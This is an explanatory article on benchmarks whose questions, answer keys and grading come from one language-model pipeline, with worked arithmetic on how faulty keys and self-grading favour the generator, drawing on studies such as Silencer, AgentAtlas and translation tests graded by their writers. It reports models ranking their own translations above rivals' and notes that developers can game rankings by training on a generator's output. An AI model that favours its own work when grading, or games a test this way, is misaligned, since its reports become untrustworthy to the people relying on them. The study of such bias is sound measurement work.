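# Benchmarks whose questions and answers come from the same automated pipeline: how they favour systems that resemble the pipeline, and what reduces this

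## How benchmarks are built by machine, and why a shared origin can distort scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions, or items, that researchers use to compare AI systems. The answers to these items form the answer key. The score of the candidate, the system being tested, is the share of items on which its reply matches the key. People used to write both the questions and the key, but language models now do much of this work. In an early example, *Benchmarking Foundation Models with Language-Model-as-an-Examiner* (2023), a model both wrote the questions and graded the replies.

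*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives three reasons for the move to automated construction. New models reach the top of existing benchmarks so fast that new ones are constantly needed. Users want tests that suit their own tasks. And as models match or pass human annotators, fewer people can write questions that are hard enough. But automation saves less work than it appears to. *Intelligent Automation for Embodied Benchmark Construction* (Lai, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers build tests for robots and similar systems, concludes that automation often shifts the work from writing items to validating and auditing them.

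The pipeline is the automated process that writes the items, supplies the answer key and sometimes grades the replies. The generator is the language model that writes the items. Scores can be distorted when the benchmark is later used to test the generator or a closely related model. Coupling is any dependence between how a benchmark is made and how a candidate is made that can change the candidate's score without a change in its ability.

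### One pipeline, step by step

*AgentAtlas* (Mazaheri and Mazaheri, 2026) presents 1,342 items about the decisions of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with tools such as email or a file store. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote every item and answer. The largest part, Control, has 684 items, each describing a situation with one correct next move out of six: act, ask, refuse, stop, confirm with the user, or recover from an earlier failure. If a user says "reschedule the meeting" and two meetings match, for example, the agent should ask. Another 400 items, called Trajectory, show the steps an agent took, and the system being tested must diagnose what went wrong, if anything did. The last 258 concern hostile text planted in documents and tool outputs.

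The pipeline starts from topics. For Control, the designers combined each of the six moves with each of six domains, including coding, customer support and web forms, and asked for extra cases of confirming and recovering. Many pipelines leave the choice of topics to the generator. In the common method that Yuan and colleagues describe, the model lists attributes such as "topic", each with possible values such as "sports", and a program then draws combinations at random. Mazaheri and Mazaheri took some of their input from outside the pipeline, extracting names of tools, arguments and domains from the source code of three existing benchmarks.

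Opus then wrote the question and the answer together as one record. Its prompt contained a form with fields for the user's instruction, the available tools, the state of the task, any ambiguity, any hidden risk, the correct label and an explanation.

Next, two models, Opus itself and a smaller one, marked each item "keep", "revise" or "discard", looking for items that strayed from the specification, copied existing benchmarks or had inconsistent labels. A program then dropped near-duplicates, defined as items whose five-word sequences overlapped by more than 0.7 with an item it had already accepted. Opus may well approve a wrong answer that it wrote itself, so this kind of review is weakest against the errors that the generator is prone to.

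Candidates were graded in two ways. In one, the candidate picked a label from a list, and a program checked it against the answer key. In the other, the candidate answered in its own words, and a program searched the reply for known phrases. If it found none, Claude Haiku 4.5, which was also one of the eight candidates, chose the best-fitting label. Mazaheri and Mazaheri estimate that 3 to 5% of these free replies were given the wrong label.

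On Control, with the menu visible, Haiku scored 94.6% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 94.4%. The best candidate from any other developer, gpt-5.4-mini, scored 90.9%. Opus, Haiku and Sonnet all come from Anthropic, so coupling could explain this result, but Haiku and Sonnet might also simply be better. The pattern only partly held on the Trajectory items, where Haiku again came first, with 95.0%, but Sonnet came sixth of eight, behind several open models. Nobody can separate the two explanations without a subset of items that people have checked. Mazaheri and Mazaheri call the reliance on one model family the "dominant caveat" and offer the scores as a demonstration of a protocol rather than a ranking.

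### Favouritism that nobody aims at

People usually associate distorted scores with Goodhart's law, the popular version of which is that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In a 1975 discussion of monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a pattern found in statistics tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *Embedded Agency* (2019) applies this remark to the goals of AI systems.

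The pressure on benchmarks typically comes from a developer who wants a higher score. In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues model this as a game in which an evaluator publishes tasks and a developer trains for them at the expense of everything else that matters. The developer only needs to know what kind of task will come up, not the exact test items. They prove that if the evaluator knows only part of what matters to society, no fixed, published set of tasks can guarantee the best outcome. As a remedy, they propose drawing tasks at random from a hidden pool. The results in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) are consistent with this kind of specialisation. On 89 programming tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's success rate fell from 75.8% to 62.5% when the requirements or starting code were changed.

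Coupling can raise a score without any of this. A benchmark can favour a model whose developer has never heard of it, because the model and the generator share habits. The hidden pool depends on secrecy to work, but secrecy does not prevent coupling. A model that writes a secret exam and later takes it, with no record of having written it, still brings the same habits to both tasks.

This distortion most resembles regressional error, one of the kinds of Goodhart's law in David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's classification, which *Embedded Agency* reports. A proxy correlates imperfectly with a goal, so anyone who selects hard on the proxy selects partly for the mismatch. A basketball coach who drafted on height alone would do this, as would a buyer who took the top model on a benchmark whose questions and answers came from the same pipeline. Regressional error seems the easiest kind to correct,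 since a Bayesian can discount high scores, but a uniform discount fails when the mismatch is large for one model and absent for its rival.

Developers can also deliberately exploit a benchmark's unintended favouritism. Once they learn which generator wrote the benchmark, they can easily raise their system's ranking by training it on that generator's output.

### Leaked items and accidental clues

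Contamination is one of two older problems that look similar to the distortion from a shared origin. It means that test items have leaked into a model's training data, so that its score reflects recall. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* tested four base models (language models not yet tuned into assistants) by letting them keep writing after they had answered a test question. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, along with the reference solutions. Counting every leaked item as wrong lowered its average over 20 benchmarks from 85.17 to 68.55 and moved it from first of the four models to last.

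*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes five types of contamination by what reaches the model: the item itself, the document behind the item, the later event that settled the answer, the general pattern of such items, or an answer found during the test, for instance on the web. Keeping the test set private stops only leaks of the item itself. Coupling is closest to distributional contamination, in which the item is new but its pattern is familiar.

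Bias from a shared origin differs from contamination. All five types of contamination involve information that reaches the candidate by an improper route. A generator tested on its own faulty answer key can match the key without such information, by making the same mistake again. The remedies also differ. For distributional contamination, Angulo and colleagues recommend making small changes to the items that leave the tested skill intact, or using new items from a published generator. If that generator is a language model related to one of the candidates, the new items favour that candidate just as the old ones did.

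Annotation artifacts are accidental clues to the answer in a benchmark's items. The term comes from *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018), which studied items written by crowd workers. The workers read a sentence and wrote a second one that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. A simple classifier that saw only the second sentence could label a significant portion of the test items correctly, because the wording of that sentence gave away the answer.

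Model-written items have such clues too. *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025) counted a word as a give-away if at least 80% of its occurrences went with a single label. In the model-written sets, but not in the human set, the capitalised word "There" was a give-away for sentences that followed from the first one. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences also worked much better on other models' sentences than on human ones. An artifact helps any candidate that picks up the clue. It becomes coupling when some candidates have had a better chance to pick it up, for example by training on the generator's text.

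### Four routes

A system that resembles the pipeline can score higher because of the choice of topic, the wording, the errors in the answer key and the grading. Yuan and colleagues define the first three biases by starting with a human-made benchmark and replacing its questions, phrasing or labels, one at a time, with a model's own. The bias from each replacement is that model's resulting gain relative to a set of reference models.

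The choice of topic matters because a prompt such as "write a question about chemistry" leaves nearly everything open, and a generator may favour the parts of chemistry it handles well. Models certainly differ in which parts of a subject they favour. In the 2023 examiner study, four models wrote questions across 20 domains, and the researchers converted each question into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. Questions on the same domain clustered together, but within each cluster the models' questions were distributed differently.

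A model may also understand questions better when they are written in its own style. *SOMA* (2026), a benchmark on understanding human behaviour and body motion from first-person video, notes that regularities in a generator's output could help models from the same family through the phrasing of the question, the formulation of the answer, and the construction of the distractors, which are the wrong options in a multiple-choice item. This risk applied to *SOMA* itself, because Gemini 2.5 Flash was both its generator and one of the models it tested.

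Errors in the answer key raise the scores of systems that make the same errors, and this had the largest effect of the three routes that Yuan and colleagues measured. Such errors are seldom random. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) traces mislabelled items to three recurring sources. Some labels satisfy one of the benchmark's construction rules but don't identify the better answer. Others are carried over from an older dataset, occasionally into many generated variants, because everyone has treated the old label as settled. And some items have no stable best answer. Each source produces a pattern of errors that a second system can reproduce.

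Grading is the last way a shared origin can distort scores. A language model acting as judge may favour a familiar style, as GPT-4 did in the 2023 study when it favoured replies that ChatGPT had rephrased. It may also accept a wrong reply because it would have made the same mistake, as *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) documents. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) reports that the biases from writing and grading a test compound when one model does both.

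A pipeline can limit a model's influence over some parts of a benchmark but not others. For *SOMA*, Gemini only filled in fixed question templates, and rules generated the correct answers and distractors from existing annotations of the videos. This removes most of Gemini's influence over the wording and nearly all of its influence over the answer key. *SOMA* also used Gemini as one of four "blind solvers" that attempted each question without the video, and deleted any question that Gemini and at least one other solver got right. In AgentAtlas, externally sourced tool names reduce Opus's influence over the topics, but Opus still determines all of the wording and the answer key.

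### Agreement with a faulty key

The answer-key route allows an exact treatment. A benchmark counts agreement between candidate and key, and agreement can come about in two ways:

measured score = P(candidate and key both right) + P(both wrong, with the same wrong answer)

True accuracy has a different second term. It is P(candidate and key both right) + P(candidate right, key wrong). Subtracting one from the other gives the distortion:

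measured score − true accuracy = P(both wrong, with the same wrong answer) − P(candidate right, key wrong)

An answer key with errors therefore gives a system credit for making the same mistakes and denies it credit for correct answers missing from the key. Whether the system's score ends up too high or too low depends on how closely its errors match the key's.

Suppose that every item has four options and that the generator's answer key is correct on 80% of items. When the generator is later tested on the same items, it is again correct on 80% and gives the same answer as the key on 90%. Both answers are correct on 75% of items, both are the same wrong option on 15%, only the key is correct on 5%, and only the later answer is correct on 5%. A competing system is correct on 85% of items, and its errors are independent of the generator's. When this system and the key are both wrong, they match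 by chance one time in three, since there are three wrong options.

| Outcome | Generator | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Key right, candidate right | 75% | 68% |
| Key wrong, candidate gives the same wrong answer | 15% | 1% |
| Key wrong, candidate right | 5% | 17% |
| Key right, candidate wrong | 5% | 12% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 0% | 2% |
| Measured score (first two rows) | 90% | 69% |
| Score with a correct key (first and third rows) | 80% | 85% |

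The rival's score of 69% is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.05, where 0.05 is its 15% error rate divided evenly among three wrong options. It would lead by five points if the key were correct, but it trails by 21 with the generator's key.

The generator overtakes the rival because it repeats its earlier answers. The 20% of wrong answers in the key would not change the order on their own. If the generator's second attempt had been independent of its first, it would have scored 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.067, or about 65%, and the rival would still have led, by a little under four points instead of five. Independent errors in a key shrink the differences between candidates. The generator's score on its own test equals the rate at which it repeats its answers, whatever its accuracy, and in this example any rate above 69% puts it ahead of the rival. A candidate that answered every question correctly would score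 80% and also lose to the generator.

A repetition rate far above what accuracy alone would give is plausible. In *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025), seven open models judged the same 250 items repeatedly, and each model's judgments of the same item correlated strongly in every setting the researchers examined. The sample came from one family of benchmarks and one type of task, so the 90% above remains an illustration.

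Yuan and colleagues also prove a general result. Let p(y) be the probability that a model gives answer y to a question. If the model supplies the label and later answers independently from the same distribution, the two agree with probability Σ p(y)². If model j supplies the label and model i answers, they agree with probability Σ pᵢ(y)pⱼ(y). Whether or not the labels are correct, agreement with one's own labels, averaged over a group of models, is at least as high as agreement with labels from the group at large, because the difference reduces to a sum of squares, (pᵢ(y) − pⱼ(y))², which cannot be negative.

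The result holds on average but can fail for an individual model. A generator whose answers vary enough gains no advantage from having written the answer key. Suppose a question has two options, and one model picks A with probability 0.9 while another picks A with probability 0.6. The second model agrees with its own label 52% of the time (0.36 + 0.16) and with the first model's label 58% of the time (0.54 + 0.04).

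Other fields faced the problem of faulty reference answers long before language models did. Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, simulated errors in the reference data used to assess a classifier. Apparent accuracy could be too high or too low, depending on the nature of the errors, and a classifier no better than a coin toss could score highly on a popular summary statistic. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, deal with medical tests, where an imperfect reference test can bias both the estimate for each new test and the comparison between two of them. Medical researchers have statistical models that correct for this, but the basic version assumes that the tests' errors are independent given the patient's true condition. Testing a model on questions and answers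 it generated itself violates that assumption.

### Comparing two orders

Readers often use a benchmark to rank models, so researchers commonly check a generated benchmark by its rank correlation with a trusted one. They run several models on both and compute how closely the two rankings agree, from −1 (exactly reversed) to 1 (identical).

Suppose a trusted benchmark ranks four models A, B, C, D and a generated one ranks them A, B, D, C. Kendall's tau compares the order of each pair of models. Five of the six pairs are in the same order on both lists and one is not, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Spearman's rho uses the distance each model moves between the lists. C and D each move one place, so the squared distances add up to 2, and the formula 1 − 6 × (sum of squares)/(n(n² − 1)) with n = 4 gives 0.8. If D had generated the second benchmark and moved from last place to first, with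 the other models keeping their order, rho would be −0.2 and tau would be 0.

With only four models, favouring one of them sharply lowers the rank correlation between the two tests, but with more models the effect can be hard to notice. If ten models take both tests, and the generated benchmark lifts its own generator from fifth place to first while the other nine keep their order, rho is 0.88 and tau is 0.82. Most people would read those figures as good agreement, although the benchmark has put the wrong model on top. If the generator was already the best of the ten, its score can rise by any amount without changing either number.

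## Exams written, keyed and taken by the same language model

In *Silencer*, Yuan and colleagues measured how much a language model gains on an exam that it wrote and keyed itself. Seven models each wrote one exam in mathematics and one in language understanding, then took every exam. The researchers compared the results with those on two human-written benchmarks, MATH (competition problems) and MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects). The models date from 2024 and early 2025 and are far weaker than current ones.

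### How BenchMaker writes an exam

The exams came from BenchMaker, which Yuan, Feng and colleagues introduced in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory* (2025; revised 2026). Its only input is a description of what the exam should test. The generator first lists attributes that questions can vary in and ways to make them harder. It then writes a question, a worked solution and an answer, checking each as it goes and starting again if it finds an error. The prompt includes some of the hardest questions written so far, to raise the difficulty of new ones. The generator writes five candidate questions at a time, and a program keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from those examples.

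The generator then answers its own question several times. The question's difficulty rating is the share of these answers that disagree with the key. If the most common answer differs from the key, the generator compares the two worked solutions and selects which answer to keep.

These checks catch many errors. When GPT-4o mini wrote mathematics questions, the two checks together raised a model judge's score for the correctness of the answer key from 0.660 to 0.987, on a scale where the human benchmark scores 1. The steps that make questions harder then lowered the score to 0.922, probably because a question counts as hard when the generator's answer differs from its own key. This also happens when the key is wrong, so faulty questions can become examples for later ones.

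The same model writes each answer and reviews it, so the checks are not independent. When Yuan and colleagues checked 80 BenchMaker items by hand, they found three with wrong answers and three with confusing questions. A model judge flagged five of the 80, but only three of those were among the six found by hand.

Some items have no defensible answer. One sample question in the 2025 version, meant to test common sense, describes a girl whose brother wins an award and forgets to thank her for her help. The candidate must choose her most likely reply from four options, all of which congratulate him and then mention, in slightly different words, that her contribution went unnoticed. The answer key marks C as correct. Common sense gives no reason to prefer C, but a system whose phrasing resembles the generator's might favour it.

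### How large the advantage is

Exams differ in difficulty, so raw scores are hard to compare. Yuan and colleagues therefore divide a model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a group of reference models on the same exam, and define self-bias as a difference between two such ratios:

relative score = model's accuracy ÷ average accuracy of the reference models

self-bias = relative score on the model's own exam − relative score on the human exam

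Suppose a model gets 66% on its own exam, where the reference models average 60%, and 50% on the human exam, where they also average 50%. Its relative scores are 1.10 and 1.00, and its self-bias is 0.10.

The average self-bias was 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding, but it varied widely between models. An asterisk marks cases where a statistical test suggested that the human benchmark had leaked into the model's training data.

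| Model | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.14 | 0.027* |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.092 | 0.12 |
| Qwen-Plus | 0.058 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.057 | 0.013* |
| QwQ-32B | 0.008* | −0.006* |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-32B | −0.021* | 0.006* |
| Average | 0.103 | 0.058 |

Claude 3.5 Haiku alone accounts for more than half of the mathematics total. Without it, the average of the other six values is 0.056.

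Contamination would explain the values near or below zero, because an inflated score on the human benchmark makes a model's score on its own exam look low by comparison. The table fits this explanation well, since every value with an asterisk is below 0.03 and every other value is above 0.05.

The fit is less impressive than it looks, because ConStat, the test for contamination, relies on much the same evidence. It predicts a model's score on the human benchmark from its scores on the generated ones, and flags the model if the real score is significantly higher. Any other cause of such a gap would also trigger it. For example, QwQ and the DeepSeek model are both trained to reason at length before answering, and if the generated exams were easier than the human ones, strong models would have had less room to stand out on them. A model that scores 90% where the average is 60% has a relative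 score of 1.5, which no model can reach on an exam where the average is 80%, because the maximum there is 1.25.

Neither problem affects the two averages. The seven models served as their own reference group, so their relative scores on any one exam must average 1. The amount subtracted for the human exam therefore averages 1 across the seven models, whatever their individual scores on it were. An average self-bias of 0.103 means that the models scored on average 10.3% above the group average on the exams they wrote. If the group averaged 60%, that would be about six percentage points.

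### Wording, topics and wrong answers

To find out where the advantage comes from, Yuan and colleagues changed one feature of the human exam at a time and measured how much each change raised the model's relative score. To test wording, they had each model paraphrase the human-written questions and then answer its own paraphrases, with the human key unchanged. To test topics, they had each model answer questions that it had written but that someone else had reworded and keyed. To test errors in the key, they had each model answer the human-written questions twice, using its first answers as the key for its second.

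| Ingredient from the model | Mathematics | Language understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | 0.0205 | 0.0061 |
| Topics | 0.0247 | 0.0077 |
| Answer key | 0.0921 | 0.0545 |
| Sum of the three | 0.1373 | 0.0683 |
| Self-bias on the model's own exam | 0.1032 | 0.0575 |

The answer key makes up about 67% of the sum in mathematics and 80% in language understanding. The model's wrong answers must cause this, because a model that answered every question correctly would reproduce the human key and gain nothing.

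The three parts add up to more than the self-bias they are supposed to explain, by a third in mathematics and by almost a fifth in language understanding. This is possible because each was measured separately and their effects can overlap. The figure for the key may also be too high. A model keying the human questions answers them without the repeated checks that BenchMaker requires. It probably also makes fewer initial mistakes on questions it chose itself. The percentages are therefore best read as a ranking of the three causes.

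The figure for topics is the least certain. Having people reword and answer thousands of generated questions was impractical, so OpenAI's o3-mini did it instead. Two of the seven generators, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, also come from OpenAI. If they share mistakes with o3-mini, some of the apparent advantage from familiar topics actually comes from wrong answers. That would strengthen the main finding, and the figures for wording and for the key did not depend on o3-mini.

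Reducing the number of wrong answers does not reduce self-bias in proportion. In their BenchMaker paper, Yuan and colleagues also tested AttrPrompt, a simpler method without self-checks. GPT-4o mini's mathematics keys scored 0.638 for correctness with AttrPrompt and 0.922 with BenchMaker. Yet average self-bias in mathematics was only slightly lower with BenchMaker, at 0.121 against 0.143, and in a third task, commonsense reasoning, it was no lower. The comparison is rough, because the correctness scores are for one generator and the self-bias figures average over several. But the result makes sense, because a model checking its own work tends to catch slips it wouldn't make twice and miss the errors it makes consistently, which are the ones that raise its score.

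The importance of wrong answers also undermines a reassuring argument in the BenchMaker paper. Yuan and colleagues argue there that a moderate share of wrong answers does not affect which of two models comes out ahead. They assume that both models match a wrong answer with the same probability. If the probabilities are allowed to differ, the gap between models A and B becomes:

measured gap = (1 − K)(a − b) + K(p − q)

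K is the share of items with a wrong answer in the key, a and b are the two models' accuracies on the other items, and p and q are their chances of matching a wrong answer. The last term is zero when p equals q. Suppose that 7.5% of the answers are wrong, and that A, which wrote them, repeats three-quarters of its mistakes while B matches one in twenty. A then gains 0.075 × 0.70, or a little over five percentage points, on B.

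More recent models show the effect too. *RankJudge* (2026) describes a pipeline that generates pairs of conversations to test how well language models work as judges. Its developers ran the pipeline once with gpt-5.5 as the generator and once with opus-4.7, keeping the source documents, prompts and 21 judges the same. When opus-4.7 replaced gpt-5.5 as the generator, gpt-5.5 fell from second place to seventh and opus-4.7 rose from eleventh to third. The other ranks changed little, and gemini-3.1-pro came first both times.

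Other recent studies found weaker effects. In *BenchBench* (2026), Zheng, Luo and colleagues had several models write exams for a panel of models, then compared the panel's scores on exams written by a model from the same developer with its scores on the other exams. The differences were "typically modest in aggregate". Before the comparison, they had removed about 11% of the items, including those flagged as ambiguous or wrongly keyed. This should have shrunk the advantage if wrong answer keys are its main source, but they do not report the gap on the unfiltered items. In *MentalBench* (2026), three models answered one another's psychiatric questions as well as their own, and none showed a clear advantage on the questions it had written.

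### Combining several generators

The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, also called Silencer, relies on different models having different biases. It has four steps:

1. **Pooled topics.** Every generator lists attributes for the exam, such as subject or number of reasoning steps. Each then sees all the lists, merges the best entries into one and writes its questions from that.
2. **Paraphrase.** A generator picked at random rewords each question, so that no exam keeps a single style.
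3. **A revised key.** All the generators answer each question. The one that wrote it reads their answers and reasoning and decides whether to change its own answer.
4. **A weighted mixture.** A program combines the exams into one of the original size, taking more questions from some generators than from others.

The weights in the last step should favour the exams with the least self-bias. Measuring self-bias requires a human benchmark, which someone building a new exam usually doesn't have, so the program uses the combined exam instead. It starts with equal weights and calculates every model's score on the combined exam. It then checks how well each separate exam agrees with those scores, gives more weight to the exams that agree best, and repeats the process until the weights stop changing.

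Yuan and colleagues compared this rule with two others, one based on each generator's estimated self-bias and one on its accuracy. Weights based on agreement correlated best with the real self-bias, at 0.861 against 0.530 and 0.343. They made this comparison on mathematics and language understanding, two of the three tasks they later used to test the whole method, so the rule may do a little worse on new subjects.

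The main test added nine reference models and the commonsense task, with HellaSwag as the human benchmark. Each setting had 1,000 trials, each with a random selection of at least three generators and at least eight reference models. The measure of success was the Pearson correlation between the models' scores on the generated exam and on the human one. Unlike rank correlation, Pearson correlation depends on the scores themselves, and it is 1 when they fall exactly on a rising straight line.

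Averaged over the three tasks and both ways of writing exams, the correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833, while self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009. The next table shows self-bias, then the correlation, for the BenchMaker exams as the steps are added.

| Exam | Mathematics | Language understanding | Commonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single generator | 0.121 / 0.786 | 0.080 / 0.682 | 0.110 / 0.648 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 / 0.837 | 0.052 / 0.715 | 0.093 / 0.663 |
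| Mixed in equal shares | 0.022 / 0.922 | 0.008 / 0.795 | 0.018 / 0.783 |
| Mixed with weights | 0.014 / 0.939 | 0.001 / 0.834 | 0.005 / 0.815 |

Mixing the exams equally accounts for most of the total fall in self-bias: 74% in mathematics, 56% in language understanding and 72% in commonsense reasoning. The weights add little. Yuan and colleagues did not test mixing without the first three steps, so it is unclear how much those steps still matter once the exams are combined.

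Wrong answers were the main cause of self-bias, but revising the key removed only part of it. Revision alone lowered self-bias from 0.121 to 0.111 in mathematics, less than paraphrasing did, and from 0.080 to 0.058 in language understanding. The first three steps together raised the key's accuracy only from 87.7% to 89.2%, according to o3-mini. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, accuracy fell slightly.

Mixing exams from several generators reduces self-bias because each generator has an advantage only on the questions it wrote. Combining T exams should therefore cut self-bias to roughly 1/T of its previous size. From the 0.100 that remained in mathematics after the first three steps, this predicts 0.033 with three generators and 0.014 with seven. The measured values were 0.031 and 0.008. They fall somewhat faster than 1/T because the scores are relative. When one generator gains on its own questions,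 the average rises and the other models' relative scores on those questions drop.

Adding generators therefore reduces self-bias, but adding questions does not. When Yuan and colleagues increased the exams from 50 to 200 questions per subtopic, self-bias under equal mixing stayed at 0.021. The weights also work only with a reasonably large group of generators; with three, they lowered self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030. The full method uses about 30% more tokens than the ordinary one.

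The correlations need some care because the human benchmarks are an imperfect standard: according to the researchers' own test, several models had probably seen them in training. The correlations also depend heavily on which models are tested. The BenchMaker paper, by Yuan and colleagues, reports a correlation of 0.969 with MMLU-Pro for the same method that has only 0.682 in the table above. That exam was ten times as long, and the 21 models that took it ranged from very small to fairly strong, which makes it easy for two tests to agree. None of the 21 had generated any of the exams, so the figure could not reveal self-bias.

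### Mistakes that all the generators share

Dilution reduces the effect of mistakes that are peculiar to one generator. If all seven generators make the same mistake, none of the four steps removes it. Pooling the topics affects only what the questions are about. The model paraphrases under instructions to leave the correct answer unchanged. When the generator that wrote a question checks the key with the others, they all confirm the wrong answer. Mixing doesn't help either, because every exam contains the error.

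The weights can even make matters worse. If six generators make the same error and a seventh does not, the seventh has the better key but loses weight because its exam agrees less well with the combined result. The weights also do not always settle at the same values regardless of where they start, although Yuan and colleagues offer a proof that they do. If two exams have mirror-image scores, so that the best model on one is the worst on the other, whichever exam starts with more weight will agree perfectly with the combined result and keep nearly all of the weight. Exams written by real models are rarely so opposed, but the procedure still rewards agreement, which is only useful if the majority is right.

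Shared mistakes can rank a weaker model first even when self-bias is zero. In a hypothetical combined exam of 100 questions, 11 have wrong answers in the key, close to the error rate that o3-mini found. All seven generators make five of these 11 mistakes. Each generator also repeats one of the other six and answers the remaining five correctly, for which it gets no credit. On the 89 questions with a correct key, each generator gets 83 right and a newer model from outside the group gets 84. The newer model also answers all 11 wrongly keyed questions correctly. Each generator therefore scores 89 and the newer model 84, although the newer model answered 95 questions correctly and each generator only 88.

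| | Each generator | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 88 | 95 |
| Score on the exam | 89 | 84 |

The newer model is seven points better but finishes five points behind. If the seven generators also serve as the reference group and score equally on the human exam, each has a relative score of 1 on both exams, and the measured self-bias is zero. Correlation with a human benchmark may not reveal the problem either. If all the models used to calculate it share the five mistakes, their scores rise by the same amount, and the correlation does not change.

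*Silencer* doesn't report how many of the remaining errors are of this kind. The key may have improved so little because the generators mostly make the same mistakes, or because the model that wrote a question often keeps its answer when others disagree. Someone could find out by checking a random sample of the combined exam by hand, as Yuan and colleagues did with 80 items from BenchMaker. o3-mini checked the revised keys in *Silencer* and would have missed any mistake it shared with the generators.

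## Translation tests that a model writes and grades itself

Wrong answers in the answer key gave models most of their advantage on the exams that Yuan and colleagues studied. A translation test has no answer key, because a sentence has many good translations, so a grader must judge each attempt. Xu and colleagues examined tests in which one language model writes the texts, translates them alongside other models, and grades every translation, including its own.

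The experiments used Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4, which were leading models in 2025 but which newer models have since replaced. The main tests were translations into English from Bemba, Luo, Aymara and Kurdish, languages with relatively little written text for a model to learn from. On widely written languages, all three models scored close to the maximum, which left little room to measure a bias.

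### How the tests worked

Each model wrote 200 texts per language. The prompt came from *Zero-shot Benchmarking* (2025), a framework in which a language model writes the test data for a task and the same model or another one grades the results. To keep the texts varied, the prompt specified a topic such as "Public Health", a subtopic, a length and a style such as "humorous" or "academic". The model then wrote a text in a language such as Bemba and its own English reference translation.

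All three models translated all the texts. The model that had written the test graded each translation from 1 to 6 on accuracy, grammar, fluency and similar criteria, without using the reference translation. Because some graders are more generous than others, Xu and colleagues converted the grades into ranks, with 1 for the best translation of a text and 3 for the worst. Their measure of self-bias compares average ranks:

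self-bias = model's rank on its own test − its average rank on the other models' tests

A negative value means that the model ranks itself higher than the others rank it, which is the reverse of the sign convention in *Silencer*. The unit is places in a ranking of three.

The ranks for Bemba show how the measure works. Each column is a test that one model wrote and graded.

| Translator | Gemini's test | GPT's test | Claude's test |
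|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 1.00 | 1.52 | 1.70 |
| GPT | 1.21 | 1.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude | 1.64 | 1.93 | 1.17 |

Claude's average rank is 1.17 on its own test, and 1.64 and 1.93 on the other two models' tests. Its self-bias is its rank on its own test minus the mean of the other two ranks, which is 1.17 − 1.785, or about −0.62. Claude ranks first on its own test and last on both of the others.

Without ties, every column would add up to 6. The totals are 3.85, 4.63 and 4.41, so the graders must often have given equal grades. Tied translations then shared the better rank. Gemini's 1.00 on its own test means Gemini almost never graded a rival's translation above its own.

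| Into English from | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bemba | −0.59 | −0.20 | −0.62 |
| Aymara | −0.16 | −0.32 | −0.62 |
| Luo | −0.30 | −0.51 | −0.54 |
| Kurdish | 0.01 | −0.15 | −0.43 |
| Average | −0.26 | −0.29 | −0.55 |

Averaged over the four languages, each model ranked itself first on its own test. The one exception to self-bias is Gemini in Kurdish, where it ranked slightly higher on Claude's test than on its own. Xu and colleagues suggest that models can write more varied texts in Kurdish, the best documented of the four languages. If so, the extra variety was not enough to remove the bias of GPT and Claude.

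### Does writing the test add to the bias of grading it?

A model could gain from having written the texts, from grading the translations, or from both. Xu and colleagues isolated the effect of writing the texts by keeping the model-written texts but replacing the grader with MetricX-QE, a program trained to predict human ratings of a translation using only the source text and the translation itself. They isolated the effect of grading by having the models grade translations of human-written texts from FLORES-200, a standard multilingual test set.

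| What the model does | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes and grades | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. Their significance tests compare the bottom row with the top one, and for all three models the bias is larger when the writer also grades. The middle row makes the conclusion less clear, because Gemini and GPT favoured themselves slightly less on tests they had written than on human texts. Only for Claude did writing the test add to the bias of grading it, and the combined effect exceeded the sum of the two parts (−0.396). There is therefore good evidence that an outside grader reduces self-bias, but much weaker evidence that human-written texts reduce it when the model still grades.

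Comparisons between the rows are also rough. A judge with only six grades produces many ties, which change the average ranks, while MetricX-QE's finer scores mostly avoid ties. In a later breakdown of the same experiment, Gemini's figure for writing is −0.17 rather than −0.124.

Much depends on MetricX-QE, which Xu and colleagues describe as unrelated to the three models. Like Gemini, it comes from Google, but according to *SSA-COMET* (2025) it is built on mT5, a much older language model. Gemini also did not gain the most from its scores. Accuracy is a bigger concern, because *SSA-COMET* reports that metrics of this type do poorly on under-represented African languages. *Omnilingual MT* (2026), which covers 1,600 languages, reports a milder problem for translation out of low-resource languages. MetricX's correlation with human ratings was 0.549 when the translation was into high-resource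 languages, against 0.599 for translation between high-resource languages.

Random errors in the metric, like random errors in an answer key, would make the models look more alike and so understate the effect of writing the test. But a metric's errors are not always random. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Hausa and Fongbe Machine Translation* (2026) found that for Fongbe, a West African language, the similar metric COMET gave its highest score to the system that was worst on every other measure.

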